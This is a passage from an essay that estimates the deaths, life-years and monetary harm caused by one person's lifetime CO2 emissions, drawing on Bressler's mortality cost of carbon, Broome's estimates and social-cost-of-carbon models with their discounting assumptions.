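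The objection counts against an argument based on chaos alone. If an act were harmful whenever someone died who would otherwise have lived, almost everything anyone did would be harmful, including staying at home. Chaos can explain how a small act could kill someone far away, but the case against emitting in particular depends on the warming effect of CO2. Bakshi's remaining objection, that Broome's argument conflicts with Broome's support for offsetting, is a separate matter.

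### Harm and wrongdoing

Expected harm doesn't settle whether the drive is wrong. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong argue mainly that people aren't morally required to refrain from emitting reasonable amounts for enjoyment, and this could be true even if each drive does a little harm. At Broome's rate, Hiller's drive shortens other people's lives by an expected 3.4 minutes in total. At Bressler's rate, the expected number of climate deaths from the drive is more than ten times the chance of a fatal crash on the way. Most people accept the risk of a crash for the sake of an outing, so a defender of the drive could argue that the climate risk is acceptable too. But the people who bear the climate risk live mostly in other countries and later generations, and they get nothing from the outing.

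Vance reaches the opposite conclusion without relying on individual harm. In his version of the cliff case, the people pushing the car only want some light exercise, though they know the passenger will die. A jogger who joins them for the same reason makes no difference to the outcome and intends no harm, but clearly acts wrongly. Vance concludes that it is generally wrong to join an activity when you foresee that the group will do severe harm and you could easily stay out. *Don't Join the Joyride* also argues that people can have obligations in emergence cases like the Sunday drive.

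Sinnott-Armstrong's counterexample is a noisy airport where passengers can't hear announcements and miss their flights. He thinks it isn't wrong to add to the noise by remarking loudly that you wish everyone would be quiet. Vance replies that it would be wrong if staff had warned you that the noise was likely to cost a life, for example because a passenger carrying a kidney for transplant might miss her flight. That seems right, but the principle still can't show how serious the wrong is. It depends on the harm the whole group does, so driving ten miles would count as joining in just as driving ten thousand would.

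The harm from a lifetime of emissions is much harder to call trivial. An American's lifetime emissions of 1,276 tonnes equal those from about 90,000 of Hiller's drives. Cullity estimates lifetime harm separately, starting from estimates of 150,000 climate deaths in 2000 and 300,000 in 2010. He extends the trend to 1.8°C of warming, which gives 540,000 deaths a year, and assumes that this rate continues for a thousand years. A person in a high-emitting country contributes about one two-billionth of the emissions, so their share of the harm is about a quarter of a death, plus 290 cases in which someone needs emergency aid or loses much of their livelihood.

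Cullity considers this a lower bound, because the starting figures omit many kinds of harm. He also assumes that the planet warmed by about 0.5°C between 2000 and 2010, when the true figure was nearer 0.2°C. Correcting this would increase the number of deaths per degree of warming, and so increase the estimate. But he also assumes that the deaths continue for a thousand years, which could make the estimate too high. In *Utilitarianism and Climate Change*, Broome expects people to adapt once temperatures stop rising, so that the new climate eventually stops killing them. If the deaths continued for only 200 years, Cullity's estimate would fall from a quarter of a death to about a twentieth of a death.

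## Deaths per tonne and the mortality cost of carbon

Nolt and Parncutt start from an assumed number of victims and divide it among emitters. Bressler instead estimates how many more people would die if the world emitted one more tonne of CO2, and calls this number the mortality cost of carbon. His 2021 estimate is 0.000226 deaths per tonne, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes. It covers only deaths from heat and cold that occur before 2100.

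Bressler and Heal (2022), in *Valuing Deaths Caused by Climate Change*, point out that any monetary estimate of climate harm that includes deaths already contains an estimate of deaths per tonne. They think economists should publish that number before converting the deaths into money, so that readers can tell the forecast from the value judgement.

### The 2021 calculation

Bressler adapted DICE-2016, a model by the economist William Nordhaus in which the world economy produces emissions that warm the planet, and the warming reduces economic output. Deaths accounted for less than 5% of the damage in DICE, so Bressler added a separate equation for them. The calculation has five steps.

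1. Choose an emissions scenario. Bressler used the DICE baseline, in which emissions keep growing and the planet is 4.1°C warmer in 2100 than before industrialisation.
2. Use the climate part of the model to work out the temperature in each period.
3. Use a damage function to turn each temperature into a percentage increase in the world's death rate. At 4.1°C the increase is 3.8%.
4. Apply that percentage to the number of people whom the United Nations expects to die in each period anyway.
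5. Repeat the calculation with some extra CO2 in 2020, and add up the additional deaths between 2020 and 2100.

For a small addition, this amounts to the following sum over all the years to 2100:

deaths per tonne = sum of (extra warming from the tonne × increase in the death rate per degree × deaths otherwise expected that year)

The damage function is the hardest part. Bressler searched 100 studies for global projections that allowed for people adapting to heat, and found three that came close to meeting this standard: a 2014 report by the World Health Organization (WHO), a 2017 study in *Lancet Planetary Health*, and the Climate Impact Lab's *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change*. He weighted them equally and fitted a curve through their projections. Leaving out the *Lancet* study raises the result to 0.000271 deaths per tonne, and leaving out the WHO report raises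 it to 0.000238, so the estimate doesn't depend heavily on either.

Deaths accelerate as the planet warms, so a straight line fitted the projections badly. Very hot days become much more common, and in extreme humid heat the body can no longer cool itself. On Bressler's curve, climate change causes about 100,000 deaths a year at 2°C and more than four million at 4°C. Most of the deaths from a tonne emitted in 2020 therefore come late in the century. An extra million tonnes causes 226 deaths in all, with 5 between 2046 and 2050 and 40 between 2096 and 2100.

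### From a tonne to a lifetime

At Bressler's central rate, the average American's lifetime emissions of 1,276 tonnes cause 0.29 deaths. The world average is 0.08 deaths, and the Indian average is 0.03.

The published range is much wider than these figures suggest, from −1.71 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.78 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per tonne. An American's lifetime emissions could therefore prevent as many as 0.22 deaths or cause as many as 0.87.

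The low end is negative because warming also makes winters milder, which prevents some deaths from cold. Cold still kills more people than heat in most places, including poor tropical countries, according to *Understanding and Addressing Temperature Impacts on Mortality*, which compiles records of nearly 500 million deaths from 115 countries and territories. The net effect of warming depends on how fast each kind of death changes as temperatures rise, and in the central estimates the extra heat deaths outnumber the cold deaths avoided. Bressler's low estimate comes from a curve through the lowest projections in the three studies. The WHO report counts only heat deaths, so the negative values must come from the other two.

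The range is not an ordinary confidence interval, because the Climate Impact Lab gave its 10th and 90th percentiles, the *Lancet* study gave its 2.5th and 97.5th, and the WHO gave its highest and lowest estimates. The range also excludes uncertainty about the emissions scenario and the climate model.

Stronger climate policy reduces the harm from each tonne. Bressler also ran the model on the emissions path that maximizes human welfare in the model, where the world stops emitting CO2 by 2050 and warming reaches 2.4°C in 2100. Total deaths from heat and cold over the century fall from 83 million to 9 million, and deaths per tonne fall by 53%, to 1.07 × 10⁻⁴. An American's 1,276 tonnes would cause 0.14 deaths on this path, with a range from −0.28 to 0.67. The low end is further below zero, presumably because slight warming prevents some cold deaths while adding few days of dangerous heat.

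### A problem with the 2021 figure

The estimate of 0.29 looks too high even for heat and cold alone. Between 2096 and 2100, Bressler's extra million tonnes cause 40 deaths, or 8 a year. On his curve, annual deaths rise from about 100,000 at 2°C to 4.6 million at 4.1°C. That is about 2 million more deaths per degree on average, and no more than about 4 million per degree near 4.1°C. At that upper rate, a million tonnes of CO2 would have to warm the planet by about two millionths of a degree to cause 8 deaths a year. Parncutt's approximation of 2°C per trillion tonnes of carbon implies only about half a millionth of a degree.

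Bressler recognises that the effect of one tonne seems large compared with the total and attributes this to the steepness of the curve, but the comparison above already accounts for that. Part of the gap may come from the climate model in DICE-2016, which Bressler later acknowledged overstates long-run warming. If the whole gap is an error, the average American's lifetime emissions would cause fewer than 0.1 deaths from heat and cold by 2100, instead of 0.29.

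### The 2025 revision

*Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon* (Bressler, 2025) replaced most of the original model. The new version covers 184 countries separately and counts deaths until 2300. It runs 10,000 simulations with different assumptions about population, economic growth, emissions, the climate and the damage from warming. In the median simulation, the planet is just over 2°C warmer in 2100 than before industrialisation. The 2021 baseline's 4.1°C is above the 95th percentile of these simulations, and Bressler notes that many experts now consider it quite pessimistic.

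The result depends heavily on whether people become less vulnerable to heat as they grow richer, for example by buying air conditioners. If they do, a tonne emitted in 2025 causes 1.37 × 10⁻⁴ deaths, or one death per 7,309 tonnes. If future populations are as vulnerable as today's, the same tonne causes 3.93 × 10⁻⁴ deaths, or one death per 2,542 tonnes.

| Estimate | Warming by 2100 | Deaths counted until | Deaths per tonne | Deaths from 1,276 tonnes |
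|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, baseline emissions | 4.1°C | 2100 | 0.000226 | 0.29 |
| 2021, steep emissions cuts | 2.4°C | 2100 | 0.000107 | 0.14 |
| 2025, vulnerability falls as incomes rise | just over 2°C (median) | 2300 | 0.000137 | 0.17 |
| 2025, vulnerability stays the same | just over 2°C (median) | 2300 | 0.000393 | 0.50 |

The drop from 0.29 to 0.17 understates the change, because the new figure includes two more centuries of deaths. Only half of the 0.17 deaths occur in the first hundred years, so over roughly the period that the 2021 study covered, an American's lifetime emissions would cause about 0.09 deaths, less than a third of the original estimate. Correcting the 2021 figure for the apparent excess warming gives a similar result.

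In the 2025 version where rising incomes protect people, annual deaths from 10 million extra tonnes peak at 7 in 2041 and then decline. In the version where incomes make no difference, annual deaths keep rising until 2166, when they reach 17.

The lower rate is probably the best to use for an American born now, because it applies to a world that is cutting its emissions. If that person's emissions fall by 1% a year and total 970 tonnes, they would cause about 0.13 deaths.

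### How much depends on income

Both 2025 figures use damage functions from *Estimates of country level temperature-related mortality damage functions*, by Bressler, Moore and colleagues (2021). They started from the same *Lancet Planetary Health* study that Bressler had used, which projects heat and cold deaths in 23 countries. They looked for a formula to reproduce those projections from a few facts about each country, so they could apply it to the rest of the world. In their preferred formula, heat deaths depend on the amount of warming, the average temperature of the hottest month and income per head. Cold deaths depend on the amount of warming and the average temperature of the coldest month. They left income out of the cold formula because it made no useful difference.

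Consider 2°C of further warming in a country where the hottest month averages 30°C and the coldest 20°C. The formula gives an 11.5% rise in the death rate due to heat if income is $2,000 per head, and 5.9% if it is $20,000. Milder cold lowers the death rate by about 2.5% in both cases, so the net increase is about 9% at the lower income and 3% at the higher one.

The evidence for the size of this income effect is rather thin. The estimate is less than two standard errors from zero, so it narrowly misses the usual test of statistical significance. Adding income to the formula reduced its typical error on data not used to fit it by only about 4%. Richer people very plausibly protect themselves better from heat, and other research links higher incomes to air conditioning. But the lower 2025 figure also depends on the poorest countries growing much richer over the next century or two. ProPublica,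 an investigative news organisation, says some of them will almost certainly struggle to adapt.

The formula's limited geographical coverage is a bigger worry. The death records cover 23 countries, including Mexico, Thailand and Vietnam, but none in Africa or South Asia. Yet sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia account for 75% of the deaths in the 2025 model. For Niger, Bressler and colleagues project that very high emissions would raise the death rate by 25.5% late this century, with a confidence interval from 6.5% to 44.5%.

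The records from 115 countries could eventually reduce the need for extrapolation. Research is moving quickly, and another working paper, *Global Temperature and Global Mortality* (Bilal, Känzig and Lisiecki, 2026), came out in September.

### Lives saved by company pledges

*Even Small Companies Can Save Lives by Reducing Emissions* (Baldassare, Lute and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to 3,084 companies that have promised to cut their emissions. It calculates that the companies would prevent more than 4.4 million deaths from heat and cold by 2100 if they all kept their promises, and about 2.9 million if they all did so five years late. More than 92% of the companies would each save at least one life.

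They took each company's reported emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys, and projected them to 2049, first at the constant 2023 level and then with the pledged cuts. They used FaIR, a simple climate model that Bressler also used in 2025, to calculate the difference in global temperature between the two projections. For a company emitting between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year, the difference was about a hundred-millionth of a degree. They multiplied these differences by a damage function and by the number of deaths that the United Nations expects each year.

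This study is not fully independent of Bressler's work because of its damage function. Baldassare and colleagues credit the function to a 2025 paper by Wells and colleagues, almost certainly an early version of *The representation of climate impacts in the FRIDAv2.1 Integrated Assessment Model* (Wells, Blanz and colleagues, 2026). FRIDA treats the world as a single region, so its builders express climate impacts as functions of global variables such as average temperature. According to Baldassare and colleagues, the function for deaths is a global version of the country-level functions by Bressler and colleagues, which are based on the 23-country study. All the estimates of deaths per tonne described here thus depend at least partly on that one study, and an error in its findings on heat would bias them all in the same direction.

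Baldassare and colleagues put the uncertainty at roughly 25%, but this covers only the damage function and the number of deaths that would occur anyway, not the climate or what companies will emit. They also assume that the historical relationship between temperature and deaths will hold until 2100, although they expect adaptation such as air conditioning to change it.

The comparison with constant emissions also credits a pledge with cuts that a company would have made anyway, for instance because solar power became cheaper. Adding up the companies' results can count the same tonne twice, because a power company's own emissions are also its customers' purchased-energy emissions. The total of 4.4 million is therefore less reliable than the results for single companies.

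Baldassare and colleagues find that companies emitting more than 1,000 tonnes a year could save at least one life by cutting 1% a year. This looks optimistic for the smallest of these companies, which would avoid about 3,500 tonnes by 2049, saving 0.8 of a life at Bressler's 2021 rate or 0.5 at the lower 2025 rate. The main point still holds, since a company ten times as large would save several lives at either rate. The study reports lives saved per pledge, not deaths per tonne, so it doesn't provide a new figure for a person's lifetime emissions.

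### What 0.29 deaths means

State of the Planet, the Columbia Climate School's news site, summarized Bressler's 2021 result as "we will kill one person" for every 4,434 extra tonnes. This wording is too definite, because Bressler's figure is an expected number of deaths.

The figure of 0.29 deaths is the expected net increase in deaths from one person's lifetime emissions, which would probably cause some deaths and prevent others. It doesn't mean that a particular person loses 29% of a life, or that there is a 29% chance of killing one person and a 71% chance of killing no one. Spread evenly over the 8 billion people alive today, it is a risk of death of about one in 28 billion for each person.

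The lifetime emissions of a thousand Americans would cause 288 expected deaths on the 2021 central estimate. On the high estimate they would cause 865, and on the low estimate they would prevent 218. Grouping people together doesn't make the estimate more certain, because any error in the rate per tonne applies to all of them and so doesn't cancel out.

The risk is spread very unevenly. In the 2025 model, 42% of the deaths occur in sub-Saharan Africa and 33% in South Asia, compared with 2% in Europe and 2% in the Americas. Somalia has 4% of the deaths but only 0.3% of the world's people. A few cold, rich countries have fewer deaths as a result of emissions. The lifetime emissions of 559 average Americans, about 713,000 tonnes, would prevent one death in those countries and cause 99 in the rest of the world.

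## Years of life lost in Broome's estimates

Bressler's estimate of 0.29 deaths doesn't measure how many years of life the victims lose. A death three months early counts the same as one 60 years early. Heat is most dangerous to old people, who usually have fewer years left.

Broome published three estimates, in 2012, 2021 and 2023, of how much life is lost because of one person's lifetime emissions. They range from three months to seven years and differ mostly because they are based on different assumptions about the future climate.

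### Why years and not lives

Broome (2024), in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, argues against counting every death equally, which people usually do because they want to treat everyone as equals. He argues that it is wrong even for a single person, because saving someone's life means extending it, which is valuable only because a longer life is better than a shorter one. Sixty extra years must then be worth more for that person than three extra months. Broome would ideally count years in good health, as health economists do, since a healthy year is better than a year of illness.

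The economists Marc Fleurbaey and James Hammitt object that measuring harm in years of life lost tends to be unfair to people with a low life expectancy. The death of a 40-year-old in a poor country counts for less than that of a 40-year-old in a rich one, who would have had more years left. Broome accepts this but thinks the unfairness lies in the shorter lives themselves, and that the remedy is to redistribute wealth to poorer countries. The effect is also fairly small, since people in Switzerland live only about 15% longer than people in Bangladesh, even though income per head is about 20 times as high.

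Life-years are a good unit for adding up how much worse off people are, but they are less suitable for judging whether an emitter has wronged someone, since killing a man isn't a minor offence just because he had only a few months to live.

### The 2012 estimate

In *Climate Matters* (2012), Broome estimated that the lifetime emissions of a person in a rich country destroy more than six months of healthy life. He appears to have based this rough figure on World Health Organization estimates of the death and disease that climate change causes. The WHO measures disease in a similar unit, the disability-adjusted life year, which counts time lost to both illness and early death.

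The six months in Broome's 2012 estimate is about 4,400 hours. That is about 8 hours per tonne if lifetime emissions are 560 tonnes, Broome's later figure for a European, and just under 4 if they are 1,200 tonnes, a typical American total. The 2012 estimate is therefore close to Broome's 2023 figure of 4 hours per tonne, but it includes illness, which the 2023 figure leaves out.

### The study behind the later estimates

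Broome based both later estimates on *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change*, by the economist Tamma Carleton and colleagues, published in final form in 2022. Bressler had used an earlier version as one of three sources, so Broome's figures are not fully independent of Bressler's. Carleton and colleagues had far more data than the 23-country study behind Bressler's 2025 figures. They collected records of 399 million deaths from about 40 countries, home to 55% of the world's people.

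They compared death rates with daily temperatures and found that both hot and cold days raise the death rate. One extra day above 35°C causes about 4 more deaths per million people than a day at 20°C would, and one extra day at −5°C causes about 3 more. Among people over 64, the extra hot day causes 47 more deaths per million.

Carleton and colleagues then estimated how the curve changes with income and with the local climate. Old people in Seattle are more likely to die on a hot day than old people in Houston, a city of similar wealth where such days are common. Delhi has a climate like Houston's but is poorer, and heat kills more people there. From these patterns, they estimated a curve for each of 24,378 regions, including those with no death records. They let each curve flatten over time as people grow richer and get used to heat, and combined the curves with 33 climate simulations.

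If emissions remain high, the planet would warm by about 4.5°C by 2100. Climate change would then cause an average of 221 extra deaths per 100,000 people a year if people remained as vulnerable as they are now. Rising incomes reduce this average to 104, and adaptation to the local climate reduces it to 73. The death rate rises by 107 per 100,000 in low-income countries but falls by 25 in high-income ones, where milder winters save more people than heat kills.

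Adaptation, such as air conditioning, also costs money. There are few direct records of what people spend on it, so the economists inferred the cost from people's choices. If Seattle's residents protect themselves less than Houston's do, the extra protection presumably costs more than it is worth to them in a city with so few hot days. The economists estimate that by 2100 this spending will be as great a burden as 11 additional deaths per 100,000 people a year.

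Finally, they converted the deaths and the spending into money, using a discount rate of 2% a year. One more tonne of CO2 does $36.60 of harm if emissions stay high and $17.10 if emissions are moderate, staying level until 2050 and then falling, which leads to about 2.4°C of warming. The uncertainty is very wide, with the middle half of the results running from −$7.80 to $73.00 in the high scenario and from −$24.70 to $53.60 in the moderate one. In more than a quarter of the results for each scenario, an extra tonne does more good than harm through its effects on heat and cold.

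### From dollars back to hours

Carleton and colleagues calculated how many life-years a tonne destroys but published only the money value, so Broome had to work backwards. In principle this takes one division:

life-years per tonne = money value of the life lost per tonne ÷ money value of one life-year

The division works only if every life-year is given the same dollar value. If a year in Norway is valued more highly than a year in Ghana, the same total could represent many years lost in Ghana or a few in Norway. Broome therefore used a table in the study's online appendix in which the economists valued everyone's life-years equally. In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, he calls it unfortunate that they put these results in an appendix.

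Broome didn't use the study's main figures, but they can illustrate the method. Suppose a life-year is worth $37,500, a value chosen here to match Broome's result, and the harm per tonne consists entirely of lost life. Each tonne then destroys 4 hours of life with moderate emissions ($17.10 per tonne) and 8.6 hours with high emissions ($36.60). For 1,200 tonnes, the loss would be 200 days with moderate emissions and 428 days with high emissions. The middle half of the moderate results would run from about nine months of life saved to 21 months lost.

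The real conversion is harder because the money values include spending on adaptation, which isn't lost life and has to be subtracted before the division. Adaptation's share has also varied between versions of the study. In an earlier version, the Climate Impact Lab valued the harm at roughly $39 per tonne and attributed about two-thirds of the total damage to adaptation, which would leave about $13 for deaths. In the final version, adaptation makes up about 13% of the burden in 2100 with high emissions.

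The other difficulty is discounting. At 2% a year, a life-year lost 80 years from now counts for about a fifth as much as one lost today. Anyone who divides a discounted total by the undiscounted value of a life-year will therefore get too few years, unless they first reverse the discounting.

Broome describes the result as very rough. The study's code is public, so someone could probably use it to obtain the number of life-years directly, which would be more reliable than calculating it from the published dollar values.

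### The estimates of 2021 and 2023

In *How much harm does each of us do?* (2021), Broome estimated that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world responds very weakly to climate change. If the response is moderately strong, the figure is about half a year. Broome called the estimate very tentative, and the economists had not yet finished their study.

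Spread over 1,200 tonnes, six or seven years of life lost works out to 44 to 51 hours per tonne, and half a year to just under 4 hours. Each tonne is therefore about 13 times as harmful under the weak response, but the money value in the final study only doubles between moderate and high emissions. Discounting probably explains part of the gap, because most deaths under high emissions come late in the century, when discounting reduces their money value most. Changes between the study's draft and final versions may explain some of the rest.

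In 2023 Broome gave a single figure of about 4 hours per tonne, "assuming a plausible scenario" for climate change. This closely matches the 2021 estimate for a moderately strong response. The 2023 lifetime total is smaller, at three months, only because it is for a European who emits 560 tonnes. For an American who emits 1,200 tonnes, the calculation is:

1,200 tonnes × 4 hours = 4,800 hours = 200 days, or about six and a half months

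The totals would be smaller for people born now, whose emissions are likely to fall during their lives. An American who emits 970 tonnes would shorten other people's lives by a total of about 160 days, and a European who emits 245 tonnes by about 40 days.

The estimate of six or seven years is now hard to defend as a central figure because it assumes a very weak response to climate change, and emissions per head in the United States and Europe are already falling. It is still useful as a warning of how much more harm each tonne could do if the world stopped cutting emissions.

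### How many years each death takes

At 4 hours per tonne, the 1,276 tonnes that Bressler attributes to an average American would destroy 0.58 years of life. Bressler estimated that the same emissions cause 0.29 deaths. The two figures agree if each death takes two years of life:

0.58 years ÷ 0.29 deaths = 2 years per death

Two years lost per victim seems low. Many victims of heat are old and some are already ill, but someone who dies at 70 would often have lived another ten years or more. If each victim lost ten years, 4 hours of life lost per tonne would mean one death per 22,000 tonnes, about a fifth of Bressler's 2021 rate.

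Part of the problem is that this comparison mixes two scenarios. Bressler's 0.29 is based on 4.1°C of warming by 2100, while Broome's 4 hours appears to be based on much less. The table below also compares estimates with more similar assumptions.

| Broome's estimate of life lost | Bressler's estimate of deaths | Years per death needed to reconcile them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 years (2023, plausible scenario) | 0.29 (2021, baseline emissions) | 2 |
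| 0.58 years (2023, plausible scenario) | 0.17 (2025, vulnerability falls as incomes rise) | 3.4 |
| 0.5 years (2021, moderately strong response) | 0.14 (2021, steep emissions cuts) | 3.6 |
| 6 to 7 years (2021, very weak response) | 0.29 (2021, baseline emissions) | 21 to 24 |

Each death would have to take more than 20 years of life with high emissions and fewer than four with lower emissions. The victims' ages are unlikely to differ so much between the two futures. More probably, the underlying models differ in how many deaths they predict.

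The number of years per death can also be misleading because both estimates are net figures. Suppose heat kills 100 more people, who lose ten years each, while milder winters save 80 people, who gain twelve years each. The net result is 20 deaths and 40 lost years, or two years per death, although everyone killed by heat lost ten. When the deaths avoided nearly cancel out the deaths caused, a small change in the age of either group can greatly change the ratio.

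The two estimates are easier to reconcile if Bressler's 2021 figure is too high, as it seems to be. The 2025 model gives about 0.09 deaths in the first hundred years after the emissions. Dividing Broome's 0.58 years by this number gives about six and a half years of life lost per death, which is believable if most of the victims are old. It would be far too low for a disease that mainly kills children, such as malaria, where Broome assumes that preventing a death adds 30 years of life.

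## Harm in money and the social cost of carbon

Broome's estimate of 4 hours per tonne includes only lost life. The social cost of carbon also puts a price on the other harm from one more tonne of CO2, such as flooded homes and the cost of keeping cool.

In *Climate Matters* (2012), Broome used estimates of this kind to put the harm from one person's lifetime emissions at $19,000 to $65,000. At the $185 per tonne he used in 2023, a European's lifetime emissions do about $104,000 of harm and an American's about $236,000.

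### From a tonne to a price

The $185 comes from *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022). Its model, GIVE, has the same four steps as most such models.

1. Project population, economic growth and emissions. In the median projection, the world's net CO2 emissions fall to about 40% of today's level by 2100.
2. Use a climate model to turn the emissions into temperatures and sea levels.
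3. Use damage functions to turn the warming into deaths, crop losses, energy bills and coastal damage, and give each a money value.
4. Discount the damage in every future year and add it up.

"Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2" ran its model 10,000 times with and without extra CO2 emitted in 2020, varying the assumptions about the economy, the climate and the damage. The mean harm per extra tonne was $185 in 2020 dollars, and 90% of the results lay between $44 and $413.

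Deaths from heat and cold make up $90 of the $185, and agriculture makes up $84. Energy for heating and cooling buildings adds $9 and sea-level rise only $2. The agricultural part is the least certain, with a range from −$23 to $263, because some crops may benefit from warmth and extra CO2. The sea-level figure is small partly because the sea rises slowly, so the worst damage comes late and the model discounts it heavily. The model also assumes that coastal regions plan ahead and adapt as well as possible, which seems optimistic.

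### How discounting changes the result

The present value of a future loss is what it counts for today:

present value = loss ÷ (1 + discount rate)^(years until the loss)

The social cost of carbon is the sum of these present values over all the years in which a tonne does damage. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a loss of $1,000 that occurs 100 years from now has a present value of $1,000 ÷ 1.02^100, or $138. The table shows the present value of the same loss at four discount rates, beside Rennert and colleagues' estimates of the social cost of carbon at each rate.

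| Discount rate | Present value of $1,000 lost in 100 years | Social cost of carbon per tonne | Harm from 1,276 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $52 | $80 | $102,000 |
| 2.5% | $85 | $118 | $151,000 |
| 2% | $138 | $185 | $236,000 |
| 1.5% | $226 | $308 | $393,000 |

Halving the discount rate from 3% to 1.5% nearly quadruples the harm attributed to an American, although the effects on the climate and people are the same. The discount rate is also the main reason Rennert and colleagues reach a much higher figure than Nordhaus's DICE-2016. Updating the climate model, economic projections and discounting method, with a 3% rate, raises the DICE-2016 figure from $44 to $59. New damage functions raise it to $80, and lowering the rate to 2% raises it to $185.

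The usual argument for discounting is that people in the future will be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. Economists express this in a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = impatience + (η × growth in income per head)

Here η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. If impatience is 0.5% a year, incomes grow by 1.5% a year and η is 1, the discount rate is 2%. Rennert and colleagues link the rate to growth in a similar way, so they discount future losses less in simulations where the economy stagnates.

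Broome doubts this argument because climate change might make future people poorer than we are, and because dying is just as bad for a rich person as for a poor one. Economists partly allow for the second point by increasing the money value of a life as incomes grow. If that value grows with incomes at 1% a year, it will be 2.7 times as high in a century. At a 2% discount rate, a death 100 years from now would then count for 37% as much as a death today, instead of 14%. That is still a large reduction, and being born later seems a poor reason for a person's death to count for less.

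Rennert and colleagues chose a discount rate of 2% because real interest rates have fallen in recent decades and because 2% is near the middle of the answers in a survey of economists. Interest rates reflect how people trade their own money now against money later, which doesn't establish how much weight an emitter should give to harm to strangers.

### The cost of a lifetime

The estimated harm from an American's 1,276 tonnes of lifetime emissions is $236,000, with a 90% range of $56,000 to $527,000. Dividing Broome's 2012 range for lifetime harm by the same 1,276 tonnes gives only $15 to $51 per tonne.

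The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) gives $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020, at a discount rate of 2%, which is close to the $185 from Rennert and colleagues. The value is $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%. An American's lifetime harm is therefore $153,000 at a rate of 2.5%, $242,000 at 2% and $434,000 at 1.5%. EPA averaged three sets of damage estimates, which came from GIVE, the Climate Impact Lab and a statistical summary of earlier studies. Rennert and colleagues also used GIVE, so the agreement between the two values is not independent confirmation.

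Multiplying a whole lifetime's tonnes by EPA's 2020 value of $190 per tonne, if anything, slightly overstates the present value of the harm. EPA's values rise with the date of emission, to $310 in 2050 and $410 in 2080, but discounted to 2020 these are only $171 and $125. For people born now whose emissions fall as they age, $185 per tonne gives roughly $180,000 for an American who emits 970 tonnes and $45,000 for a European who emits 245.

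### How governments have used the measure

American agencies have used the social cost of carbon in more than 60 major regulations, including standards for vehicles and household appliances. They began using it regularly after 2008, when a federal court sent back a fuel economy rule that left out the benefit of cutting CO2. The court accepted that estimates varied, but held that the value of cutting emissions was "certainly not zero".

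The official figure has since changed with the presidency. In Donald Trump's first term, the EPA tried to count only damage inside the United States and used discount rates of 3% and 7%. At 7%, a $1,000 loss 100 years from now has a present value of about $1.15. The Biden administration went back to counting damage worldwide.

In 2025, the Trump White House issued a memorandum telling agencies to ignore the social cost of carbon unless a statute explicitly requires it, according to Agarwala and Tol (2026) in *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon*. They add that the EPA was considering whether to remove the measure from all federal permitting and regulation. In 2022, Rennert and colleagues wrote that environmental agencies in Germany, Canada and Mexico were also using it.

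The social cost of carbon has had little influence in international negotiations. Governments set a temperature target and work out how much CO2 they can still emit, without comparing the costs and benefits in money. Broome regrets this because he thinks decarbonising without regard to cost wastes money and could make the world miss its targets.

### Lost income and a yearly flight

Rennert and colleagues estimate each kind of damage separately and add up the results. Other economists estimate how temperature affects a country's total income. Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2026) use this second method in *Quantifying climate loss and damage consistent with a social cost of carbon*. They estimate that taking one long-haul flight a year over the past decade will cause about $25,000 of damage by 2100, with a range from $6,000 to $77,000.

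One method of estimating the harm in money starts with the historical relationship between average temperature and economic output. Researchers use climate models to calculate how much warming particular emissions cause, and compare each country's projected income with and without that warming. They then discount the differences and add them up, charging interest on past damage as if it were an unpaid debt.

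By this method, a tonne of CO2 emitted in 1990 had done $180 of damage by 2020 ($40 to $530) and will do another $1,840 by 2100 ($500 to $5,700). An earlier version, *Quantifying Climate Change Loss and Damage* (Burke, Zahid and colleagues, 2023), explains why the future damage is so much larger. CO2 keeps warming the planet for centuries, and an economy that has already lost income falls further behind as warming continues. For example, a country that loses another 0.1% of its income each year will be almost 5% poorer after 50 years.

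The $25,000 comes to $2,500 per flight. If each flight emitted two tonnes per passenger, that would be $1,250 per tonne, nearly seven times the $185 from Rennert and colleagues. And the $25,000 covers only income lost to higher average temperatures, so it leaves out the value of lives lost, which makes up about half of the $185.

However, the 2023 version put the damage from the same pattern of flying at about $5,500, less than a quarter of the later figure. Agarwala and Tol criticise a 2015 model by Burke and other colleagues, which related temperature to income in a similar way. They say it was misspecified, and that it overstated the damage in hot countries and understated it in cold ones. The $25,000 estimate is therefore evidence that the harm could be much greater than $185 per tonne, but weaker evidence that it actually is.

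Burke and colleagues also estimate that American emissions since 1990 have caused $500 billion of damage in India and $330 billion in Brazil. Nature Asia's *Economics* (2026), a press release about the study, gives a worldwide total of $10 trillion. It also reports the researchers' warning that such figures don't settle what emitters owe, which is a moral and legal question.

Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, get a similarly high estimate of more than $1,200 per tonne. They relate income to global temperature, while most earlier work used each country's temperature. Global temperature is more closely linked to extreme weather, which they think explains why their estimate is much larger.

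### Oceans, labour and air pollution

In other research published in 2026, Bernie Bastien-Olvera and colleagues added damage that economists had left out to the RICE50+ model, including harm to fisheries, fish farming, corals, mangroves and seaports. This raised the model's total from $51 to $97 per tonne, according to the science magazine Eos. Good Morning America's *Damage to the ocean nearly doubles economic cost of climate change* (2026) puts the increase at $46.20, or 91%. Part of the increase comes from harm that is very hard to price, such as the loss of people's enjoyment in knowing that coral reefs exist. The new total is still about half of the $185 that Rennert and colleagues estimated, because RICE50+ started from a much lower figure.

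Heat also makes people work more slowly, especially on farms and building sites. Frances Moore and colleagues combined climate projections with data on how much heat workers face in different jobs, and used a model of the whole economy to estimate the lost output. Nordqvist (2026), in *Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon*, reports a 90% range of $1 to $108 around the $41 in the title. Yet the total fell. Moore and colleagues also used newer evidence on crops, which cut the damage to agriculture from $95 per tonne to $29:

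$204 + $41 − $66 = $179

The lifetime harm from 1,276 tonnes would be about $228,000 at this value. That is slightly less than at $185, though readers of a headline about an extra $41 could easily think it was more.

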